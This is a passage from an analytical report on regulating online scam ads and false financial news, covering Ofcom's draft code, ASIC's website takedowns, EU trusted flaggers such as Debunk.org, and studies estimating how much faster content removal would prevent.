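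Several of the proposals address failures that the FCA has found. Platforms would check that anyone advertising financial products has legal permission to do so, whether or not the advertiser ticks a box. They would also ban advertisers who post fraudulent ads and stop them from coming back. If that worked, it would deal with the repeat offenders in the FCA's counts, which faster removal cannot do.

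Ofcom also wants platforms to give expert organisations a dedicated reporting channel and an ad library they can search for fraud. Meta already has a reporting channel for regulators, so the proposal would mainly strengthen the FCA's bargaining position. A platform that left the FCA's reports unaddressed for six weeks might have to explain the delay to a regulator that can fine it. The FCA still could not order removals itself. Rathi told MPs in July 2026 that Ofcom has the powers and that the FCA would do the fraud work needed to support an Ofcom case (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

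The draft code deals with AI mainly through the tools that platforms offer advertisers for making text, images and video. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) proposes that platforms test whether fraudsters could use these tools to create scam ads. That is sensible but limited, since a scammer can make a deepfake with another tool and upload it. The checks on who is advertising would work equally well whether or not an ad was made with AI. Ofcom said it would also propose automated detection of fraudulent ads in a separate consultation planned for autumn 2026.

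The code also leaves a wider gap because it covers only paid ads. Castledine told MPs that after the major platforms restricted financial ads to authorised firms, promoters moved to ordinary posts, which the advertising policies do not cover. Ordinary posts come under the part of the Act already in force, but Ofcom prioritised protecting children there. Rathi expected Ofcom to reach fraud in 2026.

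### Australia's website removals

Australia's regulator, ASIC, has focused on the websites that scam ads lead to. In July 2023 it hired a company that specialises in disrupting cybercrime. ASIC refers suspicious sites to the company, which checks them and tries to get the malicious ones taken offline, without needing any social media platform to agree.

ASIC reported more than 7,300 removals in the first year and more than 14,000 by August 2025, or roughly 130 a week. Most of the first year's total were fake investment platforms, and the rest included phishing pages, which imitate a real organisation's site to steal passwords or card details. Smart told MPs that the FCA had removed 900 websites in the first year of its crypto promotion rules, which began in October 2023. The Australian total covers many more kinds of scam, so the comparison doesn't show that ASIC's contractor is more effective.

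When several ads lead to the same website, removing it makes them all useless, including any that nobody has reported. A site is also easier to show to be fraudulent if it claims a licence its owner does not hold. But a scammer can cheaply register a new web address and point the ads at it, so 14,000 removals may represent far fewer than 14,000 separate scams. ASIC's totals also leave out how many people had already sent money to each site.

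The method does little against the scheme in Castledine's deepfake case, where the ad led to a WhatsApp group. In August 2025 ASIC extended its removal service to social media ads, but it again needs the platform's cooperation to remove them. ASIC has one advantage over the FCA in seeking that cooperation, because Australian law already exposes the platform to a fine.

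## Trusted flaggers in the European Union

In the European Union, a platform that makes a trusted flagger wait in the ordinary queue breaks the law and risks a fine, whereas the FCA relies on Meta's goodwill for a quick response. Article 22 of the DSA sets out trusted flaggers' rights and duties.

### Who qualifies and what priority means

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the DSA. An organization applies for trusted flagger status to the coordinator in the country where it is based. It must show that it is expert in a particular type of illegal content, independent of the platforms, and careful, accurate and objective. Approval in one country is valid throughout the EU. By May 2026, coordinators had approved more than 70 organizations, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*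 (2026).

Individuals cannot apply to be trusted flaggers. Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers*, a guide from the Irish coordinator, lists charities, trade associations, unions, fact-checkers and "non-regulatory public entities" among those that can. Ireland nonetheless gave its first approval to the Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates financial firms and markets, though not online platforms. As a trusted flagger, the bank covers financial fraud and scams, including offering financial services without authorisation. It can therefore send Meta much the same reports as the FCA does, with a legal claim to priority.

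The Central Bank of Ireland's *Trusted Flagger* describes the bank as the first trusted flagger in Europe approved for financial scams. The European Commission's list shows that Austria had approved a fraud specialist seven months earlier. The list also includes Estonia's banking association and a research centre run by Italian banks.

Much market disinformation falls outside this system. Article 22 covers only illegal content, and a flagger's reports get priority only within its approved area. The list of trusted flaggers describes these areas in broad terms such as "scams and fraud", and market manipulation is not usually among them. A flagger reporting a forged merger announcement might first have to persuade the platform that the report falls within its area.

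e-Enfance (2026), a French child protection charity and trusted flagger, explains in its annual report that Article 22 also does not cover private messaging. It does not cover companies that host ordinary websites either. If an investment scam starts with an ad, moves to a WhatsApp group and ends on a fake trading site, trusted flaggers can therefore use Article 22 only against the ad.

Platforms must give qualifying notices priority and decide on them "without undue delay", but the law sets no limit in hours. Recital 62 of the DSA's explanatory preamble, reproduced by Prighter, probably explains why. Trusted flaggers' notices should need less checking and so be handled faster, but the time still depends on the type of content, the quality of the notice and the technical arrangements for sending it. A limit long enough for a disputed claim about a company's accounts would be far too long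 for a phishing page.

The Commission has since tried to define priority more closely. Under its draft guidelines of 29 May 2026, platforms should on average process flaggers' notices faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content, according to BVDW (2026), a German association of digital businesses. This standard is weak where platforms process ordinary notices slowly. A platform that averaged ten days for ordinary fraud notices could average nine for flaggers' notices and still meet it, although a court might well consider nine days an undue delay.

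BVDW wants the Commission to compare medians, because a few complex cases can distort an average. But Meta's median did not reflect delays like the six weeks it spent on some of the FCA's reports, and an average would.

### How a flagger loses its status

A platform that receives many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a flagger must inform the coordinator. If the coordinator sees reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. It can then revoke the status after giving the flagger a chance to respond. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, wants the final guidelines to distinguish a first lapse from repeated failures.

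The German internet industry has the opposite concern. In its *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026), eco objects that the draft would make a platform assess a bad flagger in detail before reporting it. If so, platforms may find it easier to reject the bad notices without reporting the flagger, which would then keep its priority on every other platform.

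Trusted flagger status otherwise lasts indefinitely, according to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups. A flagger could keep its privileges long after its staff or funding changed. GNI wants flaggers linked to governments to reapply every two years. Ireland already sets a limit, and the Central Bank's trusted flagger status expires in April 2028.

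GNI's larger worry is that a public body can use a notice to get content removed without the judicial oversight that comes with a formal order. The draft advises against approving authorities that can issue such orders, but makes an exception for a department with enough autonomy. GNI finds that test too vague. A financial regulator would be a sensitive case because it might flag posts about firms it supervises.

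### What has happened to the draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft together with its *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), which examined how the system was working. The study counted the voluntary schemes and recommended standard templates for flaggers' reports.

The most contested proposals concern how flaggers send notices. The Commission wants platforms to provide dedicated channels with enough staff, and an API through which flaggers' software can submit notices and collect the results automatically. BVDW and eco reply that Article 22 lets platforms receive flaggers' notices through the same system as everyone else's. They are probably right about the wording, but flaggers who have to paste links into a form can't keep up with scammers who generate ads automatically.

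The draft also says platforms should handle threats to life or safety promptly, whoever reports them, and balance their response times across types of content. eco wants platforms to be free to put the most severe cases first more often. Under either approach, a price hoax would sometimes wait behind a death threat. That order is reasonable, but the delay could easily use up the few minutes in which removing the hoax might help.

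The Commission extended its consultation deadline from 26 June to 10 July and planned to adopt the guidelines in the second half of 2026. There was no sign of a final text by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but BVDW expects auditors and regulators to treat them as a benchmark.

### Debunk.org and Meta's scam ads

Flaggers must publish a report every year. According to Coimisiún na Meán (2025), it must cover at least the platforms notified, the types of content and the action taken. Response times are not required, so the most useful evidence on speed comes from flaggers who choose to record them.

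Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that investigates disinformation and scams, is a trusted flagger. Its analysts search Meta's public ad library for fraudulent ads, trace the pages that link to the same websites, and send Meta a report with archived evidence. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*, Debunk.org sent 1,468 reports about Facebook pages between 11 April and 31 December, and Meta upheld 1,465 of them (99.8%). Debunk.org says these reports led to the removal of 26,255 pages and about 5.9 million ads.

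Meta took an average of 75.4 hours, a little over three days, to decide on Debunk.org's reports. The weekly averages ranged from 7.4 hours, in a week with 76 reports, to 332.8 hours, almost two weeks, in a week with ten. The overall average isn't directly comparable with the median of under three days that Meta gave for the FCA's reports, because the median for Debunk.org's reports may have been lower than the average.

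One network's individual ads often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, far less than those three days. The network impersonated Interpol, Europol, the European Central Bank and others, and offered refunds to people who had already lost money to fraud. It told victims they had to pay invented fees or taxes first.

If Debunk.org had reported one of these ads the minute it appeared, and the ad ran for 15 hours, Meta's decision would on average have come 60 hours after the ad ended. Even in Meta's fastest week, when decisions took an average of 7.4 hours, a six-hour ad would have ended before the decision. A 15-hour ad would have lost about half its run, but only if it had been detected instantly, which is unrealistic.

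Removal can still help because Debunk.org reports whole pages. In the refund scheme, Meta removed 874 pages that had posted 29,156 ads, or about 33 each. A page that ran 33 ads one after another for ten hours each would advertise for nearly two weeks. If Debunk.org reported it after a day and Meta took 75 hours to remove it, the removal would prevent about 70% of the advertising. If Meta took as long as its slowest weekly average, the removal would prevent none. Real pages can run several ads at once, which shortens the campaign, so removal after the same delay would prevent less of it.

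Given these timings, most of the refund ads counted as removed had probably already finished running. The total of 5.9 million therefore measures how much the pages had posted, and is a poor measure of how much advertising the removals stopped.

The report sometimes uses a comma as a decimal point. The "1,466 million" gambling ads it lists must be 1.466 million, because the total for all schemes is only 5.9 million. The total reach of 2.34 billion is more than five times the population of the EU because Debunk.org added up the reach of each ad, so someone who saw ten ads is counted ten times.

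The scheme closest to market disinformation used USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the value of one US dollar. Its ads promised hundreds of USDT a day from small deposits, supposedly earned by AI trading bots. Debunk.org's 182 reports led to the removal of 3,799 pages and 72,005 ads, with a combined reach of about 16 million. The running times of 6 to 15 hours come from the refund scheme and may not apply to the USDT ads. If those ads ran for weeks, a three-day response would have prevented much more of the harm.

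The mentions of "AI trading bots" were part of the sales pitch and don't show that anyone made the ads with AI. The gambling ads did include deepfakes, including one of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Debunk.org identified the deepfakes from visual flaws, comparisons with real footage and its own pattern-matching software. It does not count them separately in its totals, so nobody can tell whether Meta handled them more slowly than the other ads.

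### Why other flaggers got worse results

A success rate of 99.8% is unusual. ÖIAT's *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) gives the results of the Austrian fraud specialist, which also reports hate speech and privacy violations. vzbv's *Trusted flagger* (2026) covers the first seven months of work as a trusted flagger by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, and Table.Media's *Trusted Flagger* (2026) gives the number of items the federation reported. Results for Point de Contact, a French hotline for illegal content, appear in INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) and in a summary by Better Internet for Kids, an EU-backed child safety programme.

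| Flagger | What it reported in 2025 | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunk.org | Facebook pages running scam, gambling and medical ads | 1,468 reports | 99.8% upheld |
| Point de Contact | Child abuse material, intimate images and other illegal content | 29,640 notices | 97% removed |
| vzbv | Fake shops, false health claims, unsafe products | 60 items | About half removed |
| ÖIAT | Scams, hate speech, privacy violations | 456 items | 45% removed, 47% left up |

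The type of content probably explains most of the difference. Point de Contact's removal rate was 99.88% for child protection material but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent. A moderator can usually recognise child abuse from the image, but can't tell from an intimate picture whether the person agreed to its publication. Since Point de Contact's overall removal rate was 97%, intimate images can't have made up more than about 8% of its notices.

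ÖIAT found the same pattern. Platforms removed links to phishing pages fairly quickly and reliably, but often left up photographs that violated someone's rights, because judging those requires weighing competing interests. A forged merger announcement is more like the photographs, because a moderator can't tell from the post that it is false. A market flagger should probably expect results closer to 64% than 97%, unless it can attach a denial from the company.

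Meta handled most of ÖIAT's Facebook reports within 48 hours, but often took more than three weeks when the reports concerned scam ads. When ÖIAT put several ads in one report, Meta usually left them up. Meta also tended to keep lawful pages online when only their ads were fraudulent, yet it removed thousands of pages that Debunk.org reported. This difference is harder to explain because scam ads ought to be among the easy cases.

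This may be because Debunk.org shows that many pages promote the same fraudulent website and selects pages that break Meta's own rules. ÖIAT reports that some platforms first check a flagged item against their own rules and consider national law only if the item does not break them. The second check can lead a platform to block the item in only one country. ÖIAT argues that this sequence conflicts with the duty to decide without undue delay. Flaggers can avoid the second check by identifying a platform rule that the item breaks, as the FCA does in its requests.

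Scammers also make the evidence harder to collect. According to ÖIAT, they publish several versions of an ad, often from hijacked accounts, and put the illegal part at the end. Google's ad library can't be searched by keyword, so flaggers need to know the advertiser or web address in advance, which is usually what they are trying to find.

The vzbv reported 60 items across 13 platforms, too few to rank the platforms, but individual cases show how unevenly they prioritize its reports. heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that Facebook took seven days to act on a seller who posed as a nearly bankrupt animal sanctuary and charged €25 for "handmade" cow shoes available on Temu for €3. AliExpress removed none of the three items the vzbv reported, including a children's toy banned throughout the EU. The vzbv complained about Google to the German coordinator and has passed some cases to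 its lawyers, who can act without waiting for a platform to answer.

Results on other platforms were poor too. According to e-Enfance, more than half of the items it reported on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook stayed up, as did nearly three in four on X. ÖIAT sent two reports to Telegram, which answered both within a week but removed nothing.

### Counting the flaggers' work

Trusted flaggers account for a tiny fraction of what platforms remove. According to Euroconsumers, the Commission puts their share of the notices that very large platforms receive at about 0.1%. The table shows Trujillo and colleagues' figures for the second half of 2025. The first two columns of numbers come from the platforms' transparency reports, and the last comes from the EU database in which platforms must record each decision. Own-initiative actions are those that platforms took without a notice, for breaches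 of their own rules.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions | Trusted-flagger actions, platform's report | Trusted-flagger actions, EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 1,116 | 809 |
| X | 20.9 million | 922 | None |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 476 | 208 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 407 | 390 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 362 | None |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 120 | 163 |
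| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 million | 84 | 1 |

Facebook took about 154,000 actions on its own initiative for every one it attributed to a trusted flagger. Ordinary notices of illegal content led to 155,213 actions.

The last two columns should match, because they describe the same decisions. But YouTube reported 84 flagger actions and recorded one, while X reported 922 and recorded none. Only Snapchat's figures were close. TikTok recorded more actions than it reported, so the errors look more like poor record-keeping than a consistent attempt to understate the flaggers' work.

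Debunk.org says Meta removed 26,255 pages in under nine months, but Facebook reported only 1,116 flagger actions over six months for all flaggers combined. If Debunk.org sent its 1,468 reports at a steady rate, about 1,000 of them fell in those six months, so Facebook may have counted a report on 18 pages as one action. It may also have recorded pages that broke its own rules as own-initiative removals, even though a flagger had found them.

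Either practice would make flaggers look less important than they are. If each of Debunk.org's 5.9 million ads counted as an action, they would come to about 4 million in six months, or more than 2% of Facebook's own-initiative total. That is a generous upper estimate because many of the ads had probably already finished, but it is thousands of times the official share.

Flaggers' figures are also inconsistent. Better Internet for Kids counts 26,096 notices sent in 2025 by the hotlines with trusted flagger status, fewer than Point de Contact alone says it sent. Point de Contact's total may include notices to hosting companies, which Article 22 does not cover. Removal rates are safer to use than totals, as long as they cover the same kind of content. Response times are useful only where the flagger kept its own log.

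### Work without a budget

Logging takes staff time, and the law gives flaggers no money for it. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven flagger organisations in late 2025, then held a workshop with five of the organisations. One organisation had spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work getting approved. Few had staff who worked only on flagging. One gave the job to whoever had time, and a participant from another described it as an addition to all their other duties.

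One participant said that reporting fraudulent ads involved training staff, documenting each violation, storing the evidence, writing the report, splitting it into smaller ones, logging Meta's confirmation, and later checking when the content came down. Meta accepts only 20 links at a time, whereas the participant's organisation had previously sent its reports by email. Another platform allowed ten links, and its form expired after an hour.

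Under Meta's limit on pages per report, Debunk.org needed at least 1,313 reports to flag 26,255 pages, and it sent 1,468. If each took half an hour to prepare and follow up, the reports would have taken one person about 18 weeks of full-time work, excluding the investigation. An API would remove much of this work, and that saving is a better argument for the Commission's proposal than the wording of Article 22.

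Participants suspected that platforms made reporting difficult because scam ads earn them money. The interviews can't establish that motive, and Sekwenz and colleagues did not speak to the platforms. Platforms could also limit the number of entries on a form to keep reports manageable. Only 15% of the flaggers invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But several independently described the same obstacles, and the vzbv has publicly complained about a form with room for only ten entries.

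Some participants had sent dozens of reports but could find only a few of them in the EU database. They also disagreed about when to start measuring response time. Platforms may count from when they acknowledge a notice, and flaggers from when they send it. If a platform acknowledges a notice late or never, the two methods can give very different response times for the same case.

Several organisations use AI tools to scan platforms for suspicious content and have people check the results. This speeds up detection of scam ads, which resemble one another. It would help much less with a price hoax, because someone has to find out whether a particular event happened. An organisation that flags content only when staff are free is also unlikely to have anyone watching when the market opens.

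### The disinformation code's rapid response system

The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation provides a second arrangement, which sounds better suited to sudden falsehoods. Its signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, along with fact-checkers and research groups. During elections and crises, the code's Rapid Response System lets fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to urgent content, which the platforms review under their own rules. Unlike Article 22, the system can cover falsehoods that are not illegal.

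The signatories have activated the system around elections, including the European Parliament election of June 2024. This gives little indication of how fast it could deal with a market hoax, because participants know the date of an election months ahead and can arrange for staff to be on duty, whereas they get no notice of a forged profit warning. A bank run might qualify as a crisis, but customers would probably have been queuing for hours before the signatories agreed to activate the system.

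The code became part of the DSA's framework in July 2025, so independent auditors now check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes the first reports since the change, which cover the second half of 2025 and include sections on elections and the war in Ukraine. The reports are weak evidence of how well any fast channel works, because the signatories write them themselves and the Commission did not assess in its notice whether the measures were sufficient. X, which carried the Pentagon, Lilly and SEC hoaxes, left the code in 2023.

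### When ignoring a notice costs money

New EU payment rules would give platforms a financial reason to act on reports of fraud. On 27 November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation. It would require banks to refund customers tricked by fraudsters impersonating the bank. The bank could then recover the refund from a platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

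Under the payment rules, if a customer loses €20,000 to a fake bank ad a week after a flagger reported it, the bank refunds the customer and bills the platform. Under Article 22, the platform would face a penalty only if a regulator decided to investigate, probably years later. To bill the platform, the bank would need proof that the platform had received the notice. Well-kept flagger logs could therefore become valuable to banks, which might then have a reason to pay for them.

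The refund duty does not cover all of this fraud, however. It is clearest when the fraudster poses as the customer's own bank. Someone who willingly sends savings to a fake broker after watching a deepfake may have no right to a refund, and the bank would then have no payment to recover from the platform. An ad that runs for ten hours may also disappear before anyone reports it, in which case the platform has not failed to act on a notice.

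A separate part of the agreement would help more with those ads by requiring financial advertisers to show very large platforms and search engines that they are authorised or exempt before advertising. Meta voluntarily promised a similar check in the UK, which Ofcom now proposes to require. The EU rules have a transition period, so there are no results yet. They also would not help an investor who sold shares because of a false headline, since that investor made no fraudulent payment for a bank to refund.

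## What faster removal would achieve: an audit and a simulation

The DSA and the planned payment rules push platforms to act faster on notices. Truong and colleagues measured how long illegal content stayed online in 2024, then simulated a social network to estimate how much exposure faster removal would prevent. Three other studies estimated a much smaller benefit from removing a post after about a day, and two of them measured real removals on Facebook.

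### How long illegal posts stayed up in 2024

For the audit, Truong and colleagues used 2024 records from the EU's database of moderation decisions. They selected the records that gave illegality as the reason and measured the time from posting to removal. They left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had filed too few such records, and X, whose data looked suspicious. Trujillo and colleagues later found that practically all of X's records for the second half of 2025 showed a decision made on the day of posting without automation, which is implausible.

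| Platform | Records | Estimated mean time online | Time until half the items were gone, by the same estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

The means come from an exponential survival curve fitted to each platform's records. If τ is the mean time online in days, the share of items still up after *t* days is:

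e^(−t/τ)

This curve assumes that an item's daily chance of removal doesn't depend on its age. On Facebook that chance works out at about 3%.

The assumption makes the platforms' removals look faster than they were. The curve fits the early removals reasonably well, but more items survive for a very long time than it predicts. Suppose a platform removes 90 items after five days each and ten items after 400 days each. The true mean is 44.5 days, but a curve fitted mainly to the 90 quick removals would give a mean close to five days. The records also omit illegal items that nobody ever removed.

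The audit also makes the platforms look slower than they are because it covers only decisions to restrict illegal content. Facebook, like the platforms that ÖIAT described, considers the law only when an item doesn't break its own rules. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), about 121,000 ordinary notices in the first half of that year led to removal for breaking Facebook's rules, and about 5,200, or 4% of the successful notices, led to a restriction for illegality. The audit also misses everything that filters caught within seconds and recorded as a rule violation.

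The audit would therefore probably never include an obvious scam ad. It could include a forged profit warning that broke market manipulation law but none of Facebook's rules, so the long delays are more relevant to that kind of falsehood.

The type of content also matters. Copyright complaints made up 92% of YouTube's records, so its mean of 286 days is very weak evidence about false financial news. Privacy cases averaged 2,362 days, more than six years, presumably because people often object to a video long after it was uploaded.

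TikTok's records are more useful because they include 4,922 cases of fraud. These stayed online for a mean of 54 days, the longest of TikTok's eleven categories, compared with one day for child endangerment and five for defamation. On the fitted curve, a fifth of the fraudulent items were still up after nearly three months. Fraud may take longer to surface because victims often don't realise they have been defrauded until they try to withdraw their money. Truong and colleagues do not separate investment scams from other kinds of fraud.

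Nobody can use the database to measure how long AI-made items stay up, because platforms apply its synthetic media label inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok never used the label in the second half of 2025, while X applied it to almost all of its 218,000 records.

### Before and after the notice

These times online are far longer than the platforms' median times from notice to action, which were mostly under 24 hours. According to 2022 national reports for Germany and Austria, 80% of illegal content removals also happened within a day.

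In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 9.2 hours to act on ordinary notices about Facebook content. That is about 1% of the average of 31 days that illegal items on Facebook stayed online in 2024. Comparing averages is fairer, and Debunk.org's average was 75.4 hours. If Meta had cut that to zero, the mean time online would have fallen by only about 10%, from 31 days to 28.

In the audit, illegal hate speech on TikTok stayed online for a mean of ten days. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's median time to act on notices of illegal hate speech was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025. TikTok may have become faster in between, but it would need to have improved enormously for the time it took to act on notices to explain most of those ten days.

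Truong and colleagues are therefore probably right that much of the delay comes before any notice, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Items that need a legal judgement probably take longer to decide than a typical notice, and some may have waited weeks after a notice, as some of the FCA's reports to Meta did. The database could settle the matter if platforms had to record when they first learned of an item, as Truong and colleagues recommend.

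Meta's way of measuring also makes the notice stage look shorter. When a notice lists several items, Meta records only the time to its first action. If it removes one item within 24 hours and another after seven days, it records 24 hours. Debunk.org reported many pages at once, so this rule may partly explain why its average was so much longer than the 8.4-hour median that Meta gives for trusted flaggers.

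Those 8.4 hours are only 48 minutes less than the median for ordinary notices. The comparison is rough because flaggers report a different mix of content, but their priority on Facebook seems to have saved very little time. Orders from national authorities took longer than either, at a median of 16.2 hours. The gain was larger at TikTok, which reported cutting its median response time to trusted flaggers by 20 hours in the first half of 2025, when it received 82 reports from them (TikTok, 2025).

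Trusted flaggers' notices may still be better than other people's. Meta removed content after 220 (87%) of the 254 fraud notices they sent about Facebook in that half-year. Only 12 notices concerned misinformation, and five of those led to removal. These figures exclude 339 reports that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault. None of those reports led to removal.

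A legal deadline that starts with the notice can shorten only the delay after it. A partner can shorten the delay before the notice by looking for illegal content itself, as Debunk.org does when it searches Meta's ad library. If most of the delay comes before the notice, giving partners better search tools would speed up removal more than promising to read their notices an hour earlier.

### A simulated social network

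Truong and colleagues estimated the effect of removal speed by simulating a platform and varying how quickly it removed illegal posts. The simulated network had 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, an average of roughly 180 per account. They cut it down from a larger network of real Twitter users who had shared news links.

At each step, a simulated user might publish something new, reshare a message from their feed or do nothing. Users preferred messages that were appealing, recent and popular. Most users were rarely active and a few were extremely active, in proportions taken from 81.6 million real posts. About 1% of new messages were illegal. The platform removed each illegal message from every feed after a random delay, and the researchers varied the average delay from two hours to 739 days.

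The study compared 70 runs of the model at each removal setting with 70 runs without removals. It measured prevalence (the illegal share of the content in users' feeds), impressions, and reach (the number of users who saw any illegal content).

In the model, removal cut prevalence, reach and impressions by 95–100% when the average delay was below nine hours. With an average delay of one day, it cut reach and impressions by only about 60%, and by 46 days it had almost no effect on prevalence. TikTok's and Facebook's real delays fall between nine hours and 46 days, so removal there had some effect. At the delays estimated for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, it had no significant effect.

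The nine-hour result looks like a useful target, but it may owe more to the model's design than to how posts spread. The activity rates are daily and the delays enter the equations in days, so each step appears to represent a whole day. At each step, the platform removes an illegal message with this probability:

1 − e^(−1/τ)

The formula gives 93% for an average delay of nine hours (0.375 days) and 63% for an average delay of one day, very close to the simulated reductions of 95% and 60%. For short delays, then, the simulated reductions seem to be little more than the share of posts that a platform would remove within the first day.

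Real posts do much of their spreading within that day. If removal times vary randomly as they do in the simulation, a tweet with the 80-minute half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues measured would lose about 18% of its views to removal with an average delay of nine hours, and about 7% with an average delay of one day.

Three other assumptions make slow removal look more effective than it is. The model treats illegal posts as no more appealing than lawful ones. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the damage done by delay if illegal posts attract more attention, as a false takeover bid might. The model also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts a user doesn't follow, which would probably speed up the spread. Finally, it assumes that deletion is perfect, although people on real platforms keep screenshots and upload copies.

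Truong and colleagues tested whether their results changed with the amount of illegal content, its concentration among users or the shape of the network, and found no significant differences. But they ran these tests at median delays of two and eight days, with 10 or 20 runs each, so the tests give little support to the results for delays of a few hours.

### What a day's delay does on real platforms

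Three other studies provide a check on the simulated 60%. The figures in the table measure different things, but all describe what removal achieved or would achieve, mostly after delays of about a day.

| Study | Evidence | Delay | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Simulated network | Random, averaging one day | About 60% of reach and impressions |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Model fitted to tweets from 2022 | Exactly 24 hours | 29% or 13% of later harmful posts, depending on the topic |
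| Goldstein and colleagues | Removed Facebook posts, 2020–21 | Median of 21 hours | 21% of engagement |
| Edelson and colleagues | Removed Facebook posts, 2023 | Facebook's actual delays | 24–30% of engagement |

Part of the difference arises because one day is an average removal time, not a fixed delay. If a platform removes posts at random times with a mean of one day, about 4% are gone within the first hour and 22% within six hours, and those early removals prevent a lot of views. Removing every post at exactly 24 hours would prevent none of the views in the first day.

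Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. They calculated how long a platform could wait to remove a harmful post and still cut the number of later harmful posts by 20%. It could wait more than 24 hours for the climate hashtag and 2.2 hours for the other topic, where each post provoked fewer new ones. They used all the tweets, harmful or not, to estimate how fast posts spread, and assumed that harmful ones spread the same way.

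In *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content*, a popular account of this work, Rizoiu and Schneider (2023) wrote that moderation after 24 hours could cut harmful follow-on posts by up to 50%. That is the top of the range for the climate hashtag, well above the central estimates in the table. The reduction exceeded 50% only for the posts that provoked the most new ones. Schneider and Rizoiu also wrongly treat 24 hours as the DSA's time limit.

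In the earliest Facebook study, Goldstein and colleagues used other researchers' data on 2,551 US news pages. A program had checked the pages' posts every day, so a post that disappeared between checks had probably been removed. They identified 10,811 removals among posts published between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021. They then used the average for surviving posts on the same page to estimate how much more engagement each removed post would have attracted. When they tested the method on about 10,000 posts that had stayed up, the total error was between 3% and 5%.

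In the three weeks before the Capitol riot, removed posts stayed up for a median of 21 hours and a mean of 23.7 hours. That was too slow to prevent most of their engagement, because posts on these pages received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Removal prevented 21.2% of the engagement that the posts would otherwise have attracted. For a similar average delay, the simulation gives a reduction in reach about three times as large.

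The Facebook estimate has errors in both directions. A post could have stayed up for up to 24 hours after the program last recorded it, which makes removal look more effective than it was. But the program would often have missed posts that Facebook deleted within hours, and it could not detect posts that Facebook blocked before publication. Facebook claims to delete up to 90% of violating content before people are likely to see it. The study therefore shows that removal achieves little for posts that get past the first filters, which are the posts a takedown partner would work on.

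Facebook took longest to remove the most popular posts. Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed in those three weeks had gone viral, but they accounted for 44.8% of the engagement. They stayed up for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 likes, comments and shares, while an ordinary post gained 7.5. Removing one viral post an hour earlier would therefore have prevented as much engagement as doing the same for about 210 ordinary posts.

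In the week of the riot, the share prevented was similar, at 25.8%. On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal". The next day it began removing older posts, but these late removals prevented almost nothing. When quicker removals are included, the share prevented on 12–15 January was 14.9%. Facebook had to change its rules before it could act on many of the older posts. A new type of market falsehood could cause the same delay, since a platform won't act on a partner's notice until it has decided that its rules cover the claim.

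Edelson and colleagues repeated the exercise with better data in the summer of 2023. They followed 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian, checking the English ones every six hours and the others every two hours. Facebook removed 0.7% of the English posts, 0.2% of the Ukrainian and 0.5% of the Russian. The share of engagement that removal prevented was only slightly higher than in the earlier study, although the two studies covered different pages.

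In the later study, the top 1% of posts received 58% of all engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian, according to Northeastern University. The study covered 2.6 million posts over about six weeks, so the top 1% came to fewer than 600 a day. A modest team could check that many if it could identify them early enough.

### Price hoaxes and scam ads

Removing posts after an average of nine hours would be almost useless against a price hoax even if the simulation were right about impressions, because prices can move before most people see the post. The Dow reached its low four minutes after the first large accounts posted the false Pentagon story. If Twitter had removed posts at random times averaging nine hours after publication, the chance of removing any one of them would have been under 1% within four minutes and about 5% within 27 minutes, the time in which Bitcoin rose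 and fell after the false SEC post. To remove even half of such posts within four minutes, a platform would need an average delay of less than six minutes from publication, including the time to notice the post and check the facts.

Scam ads are different because the advertiser keeps paying for new viewers. In the simulation, removal after 54 days, TikTok's mean delay for fraud, achieves almost nothing. But in the earlier example of an ad whose views are spread evenly over 60 days, removal at random times averaging 54 days would prevent about 40% of the views, and an average of six days would prevent 90%. Cutting the delay from two months to one week would therefore prevent many more views of such ads, whereas the simulation, which has no paid ads, suggests that removal does little good after about a day.

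The crucial assumption here is that views are spread evenly. It does not hold for ads that run for only a few hours, like the refund scams that Debunk.org reported.

### Removing accounts and slowing posts down

The simulation removes messages but never suspends accounts. In the main version, the model's settings make a tenth of users much more likely than the rest to post illegal content, so they produce about 90% of it. They keep posting however many of their messages the platform deletes. Suspending them would prevent most of the illegal content, and the effect would last longer than any one post.

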